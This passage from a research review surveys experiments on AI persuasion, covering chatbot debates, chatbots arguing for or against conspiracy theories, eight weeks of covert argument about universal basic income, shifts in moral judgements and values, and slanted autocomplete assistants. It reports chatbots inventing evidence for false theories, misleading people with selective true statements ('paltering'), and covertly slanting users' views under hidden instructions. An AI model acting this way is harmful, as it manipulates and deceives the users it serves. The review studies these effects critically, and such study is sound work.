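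The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers slowed the AI down and limited its messages to about the length a debater would write. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did as well as the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come largely from how much it can write in a few minutes. The advantage might be smaller in speech, where people cannot take in 300 words at once, or between people who already trust each other.

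Participants could hardly tell when their partner was giving them false information. The share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

Chatbots were also more persuasive than political advertising in Chen and colleagues' first experiment. On one issue, whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, a campaign-style video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3. But the video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words, so the comparison does not show which is more persuasive per minute.

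These are changes in what people say, and they may not change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour, measured with petitions. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper, those effects did not correspond to the effects on attitudes, and conversations full of facts were less effective at getting people to act. In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than people who had talked to professional fundraisers.

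Most of these effects faded within months. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. A wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the AI's remaining 1.9 points. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the researchers did not test this.

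### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories offer a better test of whether chatbots move people towards the truth than policy attitudes do, because few policy attitudes are simply true or false. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with a chatbot durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The study left unclear whether the chatbot succeeded because it was right or could have argued the other side equally well.

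In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could change belief in conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. They separately used a language model to check the theories, and it rated about nine in ten as false.

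| Model and conditions | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o raised and lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about the same amount. Its ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the released version argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. People rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger, and its information as newer, when it promoted a theory. But large drops in belief were more common than large increases. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot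 argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

The study had no comparison group without a persuasive conversation, because earlier work had found that beliefs barely changed when people chatted about something unrelated. The first experiment randomly assigned people to two groups that differed only in the side the chatbot took. Their beliefs moved 25.7 points apart, which is strong evidence that the chatbot's side caused the difference. Everyone had picked a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, so the results may not apply to committed believers or to people who reject conspiracy theories outright.

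In the third experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but left it about as effective at arguing against them. The drop was partly because GPT-4o did not argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of the ordinary version.

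A chatbot can mislead people with true statements. For example, it can mention that a government once ran a secret programme and leave out that the programme had nothing to do with the theory under discussion. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering". Checking each claim a chatbot makes would therefore not be enough to stop it from misleading people.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Three of them promoted the theories readily, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the opposite, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was told to convince. The researchers had given all four models the same task, so the developer's decision made the difference. In the third experiment, the researchers kept the same model and changed its instructions. In both cases a different human decision led to a different effect, which supports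 the human-choice argument as a claim about causation.

Corrections also worked. After the chatbot had promoted a belief, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. But participants received the correction immediately, from researchers who admitted the deception. Someone misled by a chatbot in ordinary use may never learn of it, and the experiments do not show how well a correction would work after several months.

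People were more careful about what they said in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to post it. Arguments against the theories cut the share of people willing to post in favour of them by 23.9 percentage points. With the three models that promoted the theories, that share rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may come to suspect a conspiracy but hesitate to tell others, so false beliefs may spread less than the private ratings suggest.

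### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, researchers arranged for people to discuss a particular topic. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that persuading people is much easier than getting their attention. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) observes that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive models, yet finds no evidence of their effects outside studies. This is only a weak reason to doubt that such effects exist, since a covert campaign would try to leave no evidence, and its effects are hard to measure when nobody randomly assigns voters to it.

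Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service, with features such as web search, file uploads and voice conversations, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks, so that they could get used to it and come to trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups:

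- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue briefly against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. It was to do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey.

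Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (UBI) to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians of both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and a chatbot can easily bring it up when someone asks about jobs, money or the effects of AI. The researchers paid participants for each week with at least ten conversations, but let them choose what to talk about.

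Even so, UBI seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economic news story and economic topic suggestions to the service for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen UBI mentioned at least once, though it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

The final survey measured attitudes with three questions about UBI. The researchers compared the covert group with everyone who had used the ordinary chatbot, before any of them had the open conversation. Just after the open conversation, they compared the people who had it with people who had used the ordinary chatbot and then chatted about autumn.

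| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes to UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

One open conversation therefore had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. The exact ratio is uncertain because the covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, but even the top of its confidence interval is only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The one-point change in the hypothetical vote is not distinguishable from zero. In seven weekly surveys during the experiment, which asked only one of the three questions, the covert argument had no detectable effect and showed no clear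 sign of building up.

The covert effect is close in size to the 0.027 SD drop in affective polarization that redesigned feeds produced in Stray and colleagues' experiment. It is much smaller than the 0.12 SD shift in views on policy and current news that Gauthier and colleagues found when they switched people to X's algorithm. The studies measured different outcomes, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to assume that everyday chatbot use influences political views more than a feed does.

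### Why the covert effect was so small

One possible explanation is dilution. The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it counts the 40% of the covert group who never saw UBI mentioned. If those people were unaffected, the effect on the exposed 60%, e, satisfies

0.60 × e + 0.40 × 0 = 0.034

so e is about 0.057 SD. Velez and colleagues make a more careful estimate. They count only people who had a conversation in which the chatbot actually argued the side it was assigned, and subtract the share who would have had one anyway. Assignment to the covert group raised that share by 51 percentage points among those who completed the final survey. Dividing by 0.51 instead of 0.60 gives an effect of about 0.068 SD per exposed person, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

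Both figures are far below the open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD, which was about 10.6 times the effect on the whole covert group. Only 60% of that group was exposed, which accounts for a factor of about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.60). The remaining factor of about 6.3 comes from a smaller effect on each exposed person.

The covert messages were short, which probably explains part of this. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named UBI came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. If persuasion were proportional to the number of words, a single covert conversation would have about a quarter of the open conversation's effect, or 0.09 SD, which is within the confidence interval for exposed participants. But persuasion may not be proportional to the number of words. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how often UBI could be brought up with each person.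 The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, yet the effect was no larger for the group with more.

The delay before the survey may explain some of the rest. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, whereas someone in the covert group might have last read about UBI weeks before the survey. Among people who had a conversation in the final 24 hours where UBI could be brought up, the estimated effect per exposed person was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Among those who had one in the final seven days, it was 0.087 SD. These people differ from the others in what they chose to discuss and when, so the comparison is only suggestive.

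Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that 36–42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month. If the same share of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect lasted that long, it would fall to between 0.13 and 0.15 SD. That is still about twice the estimate for people exposed to covert argument, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between the headline figures. However, the studies covered different issues and used different models, and Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned second survey that would have shown how long the effects on UBI attitudes lasted.

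In a separate test, the chatbots could persuade people about UBI. One open conversation moved paid survey-takers by 0.56 SD or 0.82 SD, depending on which of the service's two models they used. Before the main experiment, paid participants had also discussed social media with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one, and the difference was 0.101 SD three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore have a clear effect when the whole conversation is about the topic, but it had much less effect when the chatbot could only add a remark to a conversation about something else.

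### What the field experiment leaves open

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a company cannot force its users into long political arguments. Their results support this conclusion for covert persuasion on one topic, but are weaker evidence about chatbots that users choose to consult on politics.

People rarely ask chatbots how to vote, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. In an analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in September 2026, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up about 5.75%. Even so, if a service handled 100 million conversations a week in these proportions, users would ask for a voting recommendation in about 10,000 of them.

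Someone who asks for such advice has chosen the topic, will probably read the whole answer, and may ask follow-up questions. This situation is more like the open conversation in the experiment than the covert remarks. But Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be more engaged and so harder to persuade. To find out which matters more, an experiment would have to assign such people to differently slanted answers.

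A chatbot may also have a slant that nobody intended. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with a chatbot about the merits of feminism. Some chatbots argued for one side, and others had no instruction to take a side. People who spoke to the undirected chatbot also became more favourable to feminism. Such an effect could reach everyone who raises the subject, and an investigator would find no hidden instruction behind it.

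Opinions on UBI should be easier to change than opinions on abortion or immigration, on which many people have made up their minds, so covert argument on those issues might have even less effect. It would also have fewer chances to work, since abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the service and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. A company could instead slant its answers slightly on many topics at once, which the experiment did not test. More users would then encounter the slant, but so would anyone who audited the chatbot by regularly asking it the same questions.

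The study by Velez and colleagues lasted eight weeks, whereas people may use the same chatbot for years. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing, but with so few mentions per person they could have missed slow growth. Velez and colleagues also only added an instruction, while a determined company could train a model to persuade, which Hackenburg and colleagues found can be more effective than making it larger. Participants in the Velez study knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them more sceptical than ordinary users.

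More forceful persuasion would be easier to notice. Even the brief remarks about UBI made people somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was biased (0.12 SD) and trying to persuade them (0.13 SD), and less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). But they did not trust it less or use it less during the experiment. Velez and colleagues take the negative reactions as a sign that a company would lose customers by manipulating them, but that depends on whether dissatisfied users have an alternative and switch to it.

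## Whether chatbots change values as well as opinions

A chatbot that persuades Ana to support the congestion charge may leave her values unchanged. The persuasion experiments measured attitudes to policies and beliefs about facts. Even on X, the algorithm shifted opinions on current issues but not party loyalties. A change in Ana's values would affect a wider range of her choices, including ones she never discussed with a chatbot.

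### Why values are hard to change

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments published between 1998 and 2019, before today's chatbots. They explain that people are mostly satisfied with their values, which are close to their idea of who they want to be, and so have little motive to change them. People also vividly remember events that fit their values and reinterpret events that don't.

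However, some researchers think values can be easier to attack than attitudes. Nearly everyone around us agrees that equality is good, so we seldom work out why, and may have no answer ready when someone argues against it. In one experiment in the review, people rated equality less favourably after reading a message attacking it.

An immediate change like this may affect only the values active at the time, not the person's lasting value hierarchy. According to Russo and colleagues, the change lasts only if the person starts interpreting other events in light of the value, which is more likely if the influence is gradual and repeated.

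Without a chatbot's influence, the values people consider important are fairly stable. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) measured the values of 2,875 Australian adults in 2017 and 2019, and found that the more important a value was to someone, the more stable it tended to be. But values do change over longer periods. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found in long-running German surveys that they keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than in youth.

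### Moral advice

Much of the research on chatbots and morality measures verdicts on particular cases. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used the footbridge dilemma, which asks whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Participants read a ChatGPT answer arguing for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then gave their own verdict. Half of them saw only the advice, without the reasons ChatGPT gave for it.

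Among people who saw the reasons, 70% approved of pushing the stranger if ChatGPT had advised it, compared with 27% if it had advised against. Among people who saw only the advice, 77% and 23% approved. The results were similar when the researchers attributed the same answers to a "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT. Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice gives people an easy way out of a hard choice. The answers dated from December 2022, and ChatGPT no longer took sides on this dilemma by the time of the experiment. But the result shows that people's verdicts can differ greatly even when nobody has given them a reason to think differently about morality.

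People also change verdicts they have already given. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 37% of participants reversed their verdict on the footbridge dilemma after reading a language model's counterargument, and 32% did so on a version in which a switch diverts the trolley.

People's values may limit this kind of influence. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate facts, but one appealed to values that favour lower spending, one to values that favour higher spending, and one was neutral. On average, the two slanted chatbots moved people's spending preferences in the intended directions. But a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals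 resisted the one that favoured increases. Some of those who resisted moved further the other way. The study was exploratory, and some of these people might have changed their answers anyway.

### A chatbot that pushes against the first answer

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong and gave them eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again.

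For four scenarios, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight scenarios again.

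When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating among these 47 people fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. Only 26 of them had also given a rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. Their average in those scenarios rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. In the scenarios with unrelated chats, the average hardly changed.

### Regression to the mean

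The problem is that high ratings tend to fall and low ratings tend to rise even if nobody argues against them. Suppose Ana's settled view of the manager is a 6, but on any given day she is equally likely to answer 5, 6 or 7. The chatbot always argues for leniency if she answers 6 or 7, and those answers average 6.5. When she is asked again two weeks later, her answers average 6. She seems to have become half a point more lenient, although the chatbot had no effect.

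A neighbour whose settled view is 4, but who answers 3, 4 or 5, would seem to become half a point stricter for the same reason. This is regression to the mean, in which an unusually high or low measurement tends to be followed by one closer to the average. The stable average in the scenarios with unrelated chats does not rule out this effect, because that average combines high and low first answers. If Ana's ratings fall from 6.5 to 6 and her neighbour's rise from 3.5 to 4, their combined average is 5 both times.

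Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the comparison scenarios into those participants had first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five-minute conversation, and the chatbot's effect remained significant in both directions, though only barely for leniency (p = 0.045). Regression to the mean is therefore unlikely to explain the immediate effect. But thinking about a case for five minutes might itself make people's judgements less extreme, and the comparison cannot rule this out because those participants chatted about unrelated topics.

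The check is less reassuring about the following two weeks, when high ratings in the comparison scenarios fell significantly. Teng and colleagues attribute this fall to regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had already lowered did not fall much further. They take this as evidence that persuasion lasted, but it means that the difference due to the chatbot shrank as the comparison ratings fell. They do not report a direct test, which would compare the change from the first rating to the two-week rating in both groups. For strictness, the two-week check included only about 20 people and was inconclusive.

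### The reported effect sizes

The paper's abstract also describes the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, with effect sizes (Cohen's d, measured in standard deviations) of 0.735 to 1.576 just after the conversation and 1.038 to 2.069 at follow-up. The main text gives the last figure as 2.269.

Neither version fits the paper's significance tests. When the same people answer twice, d is usually the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, and the test statistic t is d × √n, where n is the number of people. With 26 people, a d of 2.269 would give a t of about 11.6, which would almost never occur by chance. The paper reports p = 0.008 after correcting for three comparisons, which corresponds to a t of about 3.3.

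The figures fit if 2.269 is the standard deviation of the changes and not the effect size. Then d = 1.48 ÷ 2.269 = 0.65, and t = 0.65 × √26 = 3.3. The same explanation fits the other effect sizes for these 26 people:

| Direction and time | Average change in rating | Reported d | Recalculated d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter, just after | +1.25 | 1.576 | 0.79 |
| Stricter, two weeks later | +1.48 | 2.269 | 0.65 |
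| More lenient, just after | −0.39 | 0.735 | 0.54 |
| More lenient, two weeks later | −0.53 | 1.038 | 0.51 |

The recalculated effects are still substantial, but they did not grow. The paper itself found no significant difference between ratings given just after the conversation and those given two weeks later.

### Whether a verdict measures a value

As defined at the start, a rating of the manager's behaviour is an attitude to a particular act. The chatbot was instructed to argue for leniency by raising points such as pressure on the person or the chance to put things right. Someone who imagines that the company's owner forced the manager to act may give a lower rating while caring about fairness as much as before.

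Teng and colleagues point out that the same people became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, which they take as evidence that the chatbot caused the changes. But this mixed pattern also makes a change in values less likely. If someone had come to care less about fairness, we would expect more lenient ratings of every unfair act, including acts the chatbot never mentioned. Participants' views on punishment also changed little and inconsistently. The researchers could have tested for a change in values by adding new scenarios at the follow-up or using a values questionnaire like Schwartz's.

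### Chatbots with opposite principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of regression to the mean by randomly assigning the direction of persuasion. Their chatbots discussed 20 moral dilemmas with 124 people. One chatbot reasoned from moral rules, such as a rule against killing, and the other favored whichever choice would produce the best overall outcome. The two groups had nearly identical scores a week earlier, so regression to the mean should have affected both equally.

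The researchers measured two general inclinations, one towards following moral rules and one towards producing the best outcome. In half the dilemmas, causing harm brought a greater benefit, so the two inclinations conflicted. In the other half, the benefit was too small to justify the harm, so both favoured refusing. If someone refuses in a proportion c of the cases without conflict and a proportion i of the cases with conflict, the standard formulas are:

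- outcome-based inclination, U = c − i
- rule-based inclination, D = i ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose Ana refuses in nine of the ten cases without conflict and six of the ten with conflict. Her U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her D is 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.86. If she later refuses in only three of the cases with conflict, U rises to 0.6 and D falls to 0.75. These scores are closer to values than a single verdict is, because they describe the standard a person applies across many cases.

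Just after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 SD in rule-based inclination and 0.98 SD in outcome-based inclination, with each group leaning further toward its chatbot's principle. Two weeks later, when participants answered without a chatbot, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73 SD. This is the best evidence here that a chatbot's moral influence can outlast the conversation. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the chatbots' arguments. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so people may instead have remembered the answers they reached with the chatbot.

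A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the influence extended to other issues. After discussing the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies, such as compulsory organ donation, that the chatbots had not been instructed to discuss. A third group answered without a chatbot. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based inclination, which in turn made them less favourable to nearly all the policies. The outcome-based chatbot had no comparable effect.

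The researchers estimated the chatbot's effect on policy views by multiplying its effect on people's inclination to reason from rules by the link between that inclination and their policy views. They randomly assigned the chatbot but not the inclination, so something else may explain the link. For example, religious people might both reason more from rules and oppose abortion, in which case raising someone's rule-based score would not necessarily change their view of abortion. Comparing policy support between people who used the chatbot and people who did not would give more direct evidence.

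### A chatbot with nothing to promote

Rahman and colleagues measured values with Schwartz's questionnaire, and their chatbots did not try to persuade anyone. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read a stranger's real dilemma, wrote advice, and answered a different third of the questionnaire. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy.

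In the second round, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or promote any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody used AI in the first or third round.

The main measure, personal focus, is a person's average priority for openness to change and self-enhancement minus their average for conservation and self-transcendence. Compared with the people who only read the summary, personal focus rose by 0.43 points (0.51 SD) with ChatGPT, 0.38 (0.46 SD) with Claude and 0.31 (0.37 SD) with Gemini, on a six-point scale. The increase came mainly from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Self-transcendence scores barely changed before the correction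 for people's average ratings, so participants did not report caring much less about others.

By the next dilemma, the differences had shrunk almost to zero, ranging from −0.06 to 0.08 points. The chatbot users' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points, and the comparison group's had risen by 0.11. The shift looks like a change in the values people drew on while making a judgement, rather than in how they rank their values over the long term. A brief shift could still matter to someone who decides about a job during the conversation. But the participants were advising strangers, and the researchers did not score which option they recommended, so it is unknown whether the shift affected their advice.

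It is also unclear whether the chatbots' replies caused the shift. People who used a chatbot spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second round than people who read the summary, and they had to write messages of their own. This extra reflection could explain some of the shift. In earlier experiments that Russo and colleagues review, just listing reasons for and against a value changed how important people rated it. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask a comparison group to spend the same time writing about the dilemma without a chatbot.

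The agreement between the three chatbots is weaker confirmation than three independent results would be, because Rahman and colleagues compared them all with the same 50 people. If that group had an unusually small rise in personal focus by chance, all three effects would look too large. The chatbots also had the same instructions and opening question. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the shift may reflect the Western, individualistic leaning that other studies have found in commercial models, but they did not test this. If the chatbots did cause the shift, they did so despite instructions to stay neutral, which would mean that chatbots can change users' priorities without anyone intending it.

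### Value change without AI

Ordinary experiences can have effects of a similar size. Russo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people familiar with both Chinese and Western culture looked at ten pictures representing one culture or the other. Western pictures increased the importance people gave to personal-focused values by 0.40 SD, about as much as the chatbots did. Scenes from the film *Into the Wild* increased the importance of universalism by 0.40 SD and reduced the importance of conservation by 0.53 SD. These sizes are only roughly comparable because the studies used different questionnaires and comparisons, but the results give no reason to think that chatbots are unusually good at shifting values in the short term.

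Some changes lasted longer. Arieli and colleagues designed a 30-minute session to make people value helping others more. Participants read evidence that people are kinder than most of us realize, recalled a time when they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. The effect was 0.53 SD immediately afterward and, in a separate experiment, 0.43 SD four weeks later. A chatbot could easily lead someone through similar exercises and repeat them every week. We don't know whether repetition would make the change permanent. Only one of the 25 experiments in the review included a follow-up after three months.

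### What a study of lasting change would need

To find out whether chatbots change lasting values, researchers would have to measure people's values before they start using a chatbot and several times over the following year. The later surveys should not come straight after a conversation, or they would record whatever the conversation had brought to mind. They should also cover values and situations the chatbot had not discussed, so that participants could not just repeat remembered answers.

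Researchers would struggle to keep a comparison group from using chatbots for a year. They could instead randomly assign people to differently designed chatbots, as Lyu and colleagues did. This would show the effect of the design, but not the effect of using a chatbot at all.

The study would also have to be large. Each of two groups needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. An effect of 0.4 SD requires about 98 people per group, but an effect of 0.1 SD, which is close to the effect of X's algorithm on political opinions, requires 1,570. Many participants would drop out. Of the 7,453 people who took the first values survey in Lake and colleagues' project, only 39% took the one two years later. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit more than 8,000 people to finish with 1,570 in each group.

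People who dropped out of the Australian study were younger on average and gave more weight to achievement, power and stimulation. If a chatbot made ambitious people more likely to drop out, the remaining users would seem to have become less ambitious, even if no one's values had changed.

The studies by Teng and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues both ended after two weeks. Velez and colleagues' experiment on covert persuasion followed people for eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use, but it measured their attitudes to universal basic income, not their values. A similar experiment could add a values questionnaire at little extra cost.

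Surveys that already track values could also provide evidence if they started asking about chatbot use. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only a handful of studies that follow adults' values over time, most with between three months and three years between measurements. But if heavy users came to value achievement more, it might only mean that people who were already becoming more ambitious had turned to chatbots for help with their work.

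## How writing assistants and agreeable chatbots influence their users

People mostly open a word processor or a chatbot to get something done, such as answering an email or working out what to say to a partner. The software can influence them even if they never ask for an opinion. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had little effect when it inserted remarks about universal basic income into conversations about other things. A writing assistant has a better opportunity to influence users because its suggestions concern the subject they are already writing about and appear in their own text.

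### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third, chosen at random, wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which the researchers had given hidden instructions to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. A suggestion appeared when a writer paused for about a second and a half, and the writer could accept it word by word with the tab key.

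Each assistant made people about twice as likely to argue its side in a given sentence. In a survey after the task, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD. The posts shifted by about 0.5 SD, so judging these people's opinions by their posts would overestimate how much they had changed.

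Some participants may just have wanted to finish quickly. The assistant had the largest effect on posts that took less than 160 seconds to write, but it still had an effect of 0.34 SD on those that took four to six minutes. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose view the assistant supported thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. These figures are rough because the researchers asked about people's original views only after the task, when the assistant might already have affected their answers.

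Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published two further experiments in 2026, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose autocomplete favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided. Another group read a list of the same arguments before writing without the assistant, and their opinions moved less. About 30% of people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions still shifted.

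In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, and people without one did not. Warning some participants about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift, nor did telling others straight afterwards. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

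Warnings had worked somewhat better in Vicente and Matute's experiments, where people learned a biased way of reading tissue images from an AI. But those participants could check the AI's answers against the image, while a one-sided argument about the death penalty may contain no false statements for readers to notice.

In Velez and colleagues' study, one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes to universal basic income by about half a point. Mor Naaman, who worked on both co-writing studies, told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. For autocomplete to do that, a widely used assistant would need a consistent slant on the election, and its effect would have to last until polling day. The co-writing studies used assistants with a deliberately strong slant and measured only short-term effects.

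### Why writing might change the writer

Jakesch and colleagues favour an explanation based on self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. Suppose Ana has no firm view of the congestion charge. She writes to her council with an assistant's help, reads over her letter, which supports the charge, and concludes that she must be in favour of it.

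Williams-Ceci told Dolan about two other possible explanations. Ana might feel uncomfortable that her letter doesn't match her opinion, and adjust her opinion to fit. Or the arguments she has just worked with might come to mind more easily when she answers a survey about her views. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

New information seems to explain only part of the shift in opinion, since reading the arguments as a list had less effect. The shift among people who accepted no suggestions is harder to explain. If Ana infers her opinion from her own letter, the assistant must have somehow influenced what she wrote, even though she used none of its words.

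In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found signs that writing assistants can influence how their users think. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, playing back a recording of each session and asking what the writer had been thinking. Many had stopped to think and found that the assistant had already suggested a complete sentence. "I'm not in my head thinking," one said. "I'm reading." Judging whether they agreed with the suggestion took less effort than composing their own sentence.

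Another participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes wrote about its topic, if only to argue against it. Participants generally felt in control because they could delete or change anything, though they could not control which ideas the assistant offered.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97, and of writing about it in one's own words by 1.65. For example, if 20% of people would have raised a topic in their own words without seeing a suggestion, about 29% would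 do so after seeing one.

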